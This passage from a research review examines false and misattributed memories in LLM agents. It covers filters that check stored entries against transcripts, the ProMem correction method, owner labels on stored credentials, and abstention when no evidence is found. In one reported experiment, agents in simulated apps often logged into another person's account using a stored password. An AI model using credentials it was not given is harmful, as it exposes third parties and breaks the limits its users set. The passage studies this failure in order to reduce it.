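| Conversations and checking model | Correct entries stored | False entries stored | False share of stored entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5-32B | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1 |
| LoCoMo, Llama-3.3-70B | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 19.0 |
| Multi-Session Chat, Qwen2.5-32B | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7 |

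The filter helped in every case, since half of the entries would have been false without it. But with Qwen it also rejected 42% of the correct LoCoMo entries and let through more than half of the false ones from Multi-Session Chat. Like the source filter in EAL-Bench, which blocked more legitimate actions than forbidden ones, it can do more harm than good. On the artificial texts, only 1.2% of the stored entries were false, but Zhang and Li treat that result as an upper limit on performance.

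Merged episodes are harder to catch because all their parts are in the history. When Liu and Zhao gave Gemma passages beyond those an entry cited, it kept 95.5% of the sound entries with incomplete citations, up from 58.0%. But it also accepted more of the unsupported entries, 76.9% compared with 66.7% before.

Checking an entry one fact at a time can miss most unsupported connections. In a controlled test, Qwen detected 16.5% of them when it checked facts separately and 60.8% when it judged the entry as a whole. Gemma's detection rate rose from zero to 93.7%. Longer checklists can also make a model reject sound entries. When Liu and Zhao added four checks that a sound entry should pass, Gemma's acceptance of sound entries fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. Qwen's acceptance rate barely changed, so an operator has to test the model that will do the checking.

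Yang and colleagues use the dialogue to correct memory entries as well as to accept or reject them. Their method, ProMem, extracts details and events separately, then adds events that the first draft missed. It compares each entry with the most relevant message. If the message doesn't support the entry, ProMem splits the entry into single facts and has a model correct or delete the unsupported ones. Finally, it checks possible connections between events against the dialogue.

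| Method on HaluMem | True memories stored (%) | Memory accuracy (%) | Answers with invented content (%) | Answers with missing content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 54.03 | 92.64 | 25.13 | 24.27 |
| ProMem without the fact check | 80.84 | 93.43 | 21.40 | 18.25 |
| Full ProMem | 81.37 | 94.68 | 17.43 | 19.14 |

Most of the improvement is in completeness. The fact check reduced invention by about four percentage points but slightly increased the amount of missing content. It may also damage accurate entries, because it compares all the facts in an entry with one message. An entry that correctly draws on two messages could lose half of its content.

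The accuracy figures probably leave out many false memories. Yang and colleagues list 86.26% for Mem0, the figure Chen and colleagues reported for entries on subjects in HaluMem's answer key. Most of the errors Chen and colleagues found were in entries on other subjects. If Yang and colleagues measured ProMem the same way, its 94.68% doesn't show how many of its entries on other subjects were false.

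### Put the source where the model will use it

Keeping the right source in an entry doesn't guarantee that the answering model will take it into account. Kwon found that agents mostly ignored an attribution to a user when deciding whether to grant a request. But Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Credential Is It?* that labeling a password with its owner's name had a much larger effect.

In one experiment, agents worked on tasks in a simulated set of apps, with one of the user's stored passwords replaced by another person's. The agent could always look up the correct password. The table shows the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent used the other person's account.

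| How the memory entry named the owner | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| Record with the owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Record with the owner at the start | 4 | 3 |
| Sentence about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 |
| The same sentence with the owner's name in it | 0 | 1 |
| Record with the wrong owner at the start | 32 | 30 |
| Sentence with the wrong owner's name in it | 13 | 19 |

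Across all seven models tested, adding the owner's name to the sentence reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. The effect was just as strong when the usernames were phone numbers, so the models weren't simply matching names with usernames. A general instruction to use only the user's own passwords worked less well, reducing misuse from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

So's and Kwon's results may differ because an owner's name determines whether an agent may use a password, while a speaker's name doesn't determine whether a claim is true. So and colleagues did not test statements. Finding out whether the position of a speaker's name matters as much would require repeating their comparison with sentences such as "Maya said that the disk was full."

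The last two rows of the table show that a label helps only if it is correct. When the record started with the wrong owner, the agents misused the password about as often as when it named no owner. A program should therefore copy the speaker and message number from the transcript, rather than leave the memory writer to supply them. The name also has to identify one person. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test with correct keys, all 145 prompts that contained a fact about the wrong person came from the 223 queries where two people shared a first name. In 94 of those prompts, the right fact came before the wrong one.

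Labels can also reduce performance. When the store contained only the user's own passwords, each model completed three to five fewer tasks if the sentences included the owner's name.

### Decline when the record gives no answer

The last remedy is for the agent to say when it can't answer a question from its record. This can stop it from inventing an answer, but not from repeating a false entry in that record.

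Models can decline to answer most easily when the search returns nothing. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model given no evidence and an instruction for that situation declined 91.1% of the harder questions. Most searches, however, return a fixed number of entries even when none contains the answer. Deng and Sinchaisri tried two ways of returning nothing in that case. The first relied on advance information about what kinds of fact the store could hold, and it worked reliably on their artificial data. The second used only relevance scores and shared words, and it did not generalize to other data.

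Jin and colleagues instruct MEMIR's answering model to report insufficient evidence when its claims don't cover the question. They tested this on BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 400 questions in ten categories about conversations of about 100,000 tokens. MEMIR scored 37.5 on abstention, and the next best system scored 25.0. If the category has 40 questions, each marked right or wrong, MEMIR got 15 right and the other system got 10. Even if MEMIR got the same ten right plus five more, which is the best case for it, the difference would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level. MEMIR scored 15.0 with the smaller model Qwen3-14B. Requiring a citation for every claim may have helped, but the system still failed most of these questions.

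### Questions to ask about a claim of reliable memory

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed work on tracing what agents do and found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from source to action. They also distinguish what influenced an action from what supported it, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A developer's list of the entries an agent used is therefore not proof that the entries justified its answer. Someone judging a claim that an agent's memory is reliable can ask:

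1. Did the developer check the memory store against the transcript, or only grade the answers?
2. Does the score include questions that the history cannot answer, each paired with a similar one that it can?
3. Are there separate counts for invented events, merged episodes, misattributions and omissions?
4. Did the agent make its own statements and use real tools during the test, and did some questions ask who said something without giving it away?
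5. Does a program copy the source labels from the transcript, or does a model write them?
6. How many true memories did the safeguards reject for each false one they stopped?
7. How many sessions and rewrites came before the questions, and could the agent still correct an early error?
8. How many separate histories are behind the score, and is the improvement larger than the errors in the answer key and the judge?
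9. Did anyone sort the remaining errors by direction, with equal room for errors both ways, and compare the agent's memories of its own work with its memories of another agent's?
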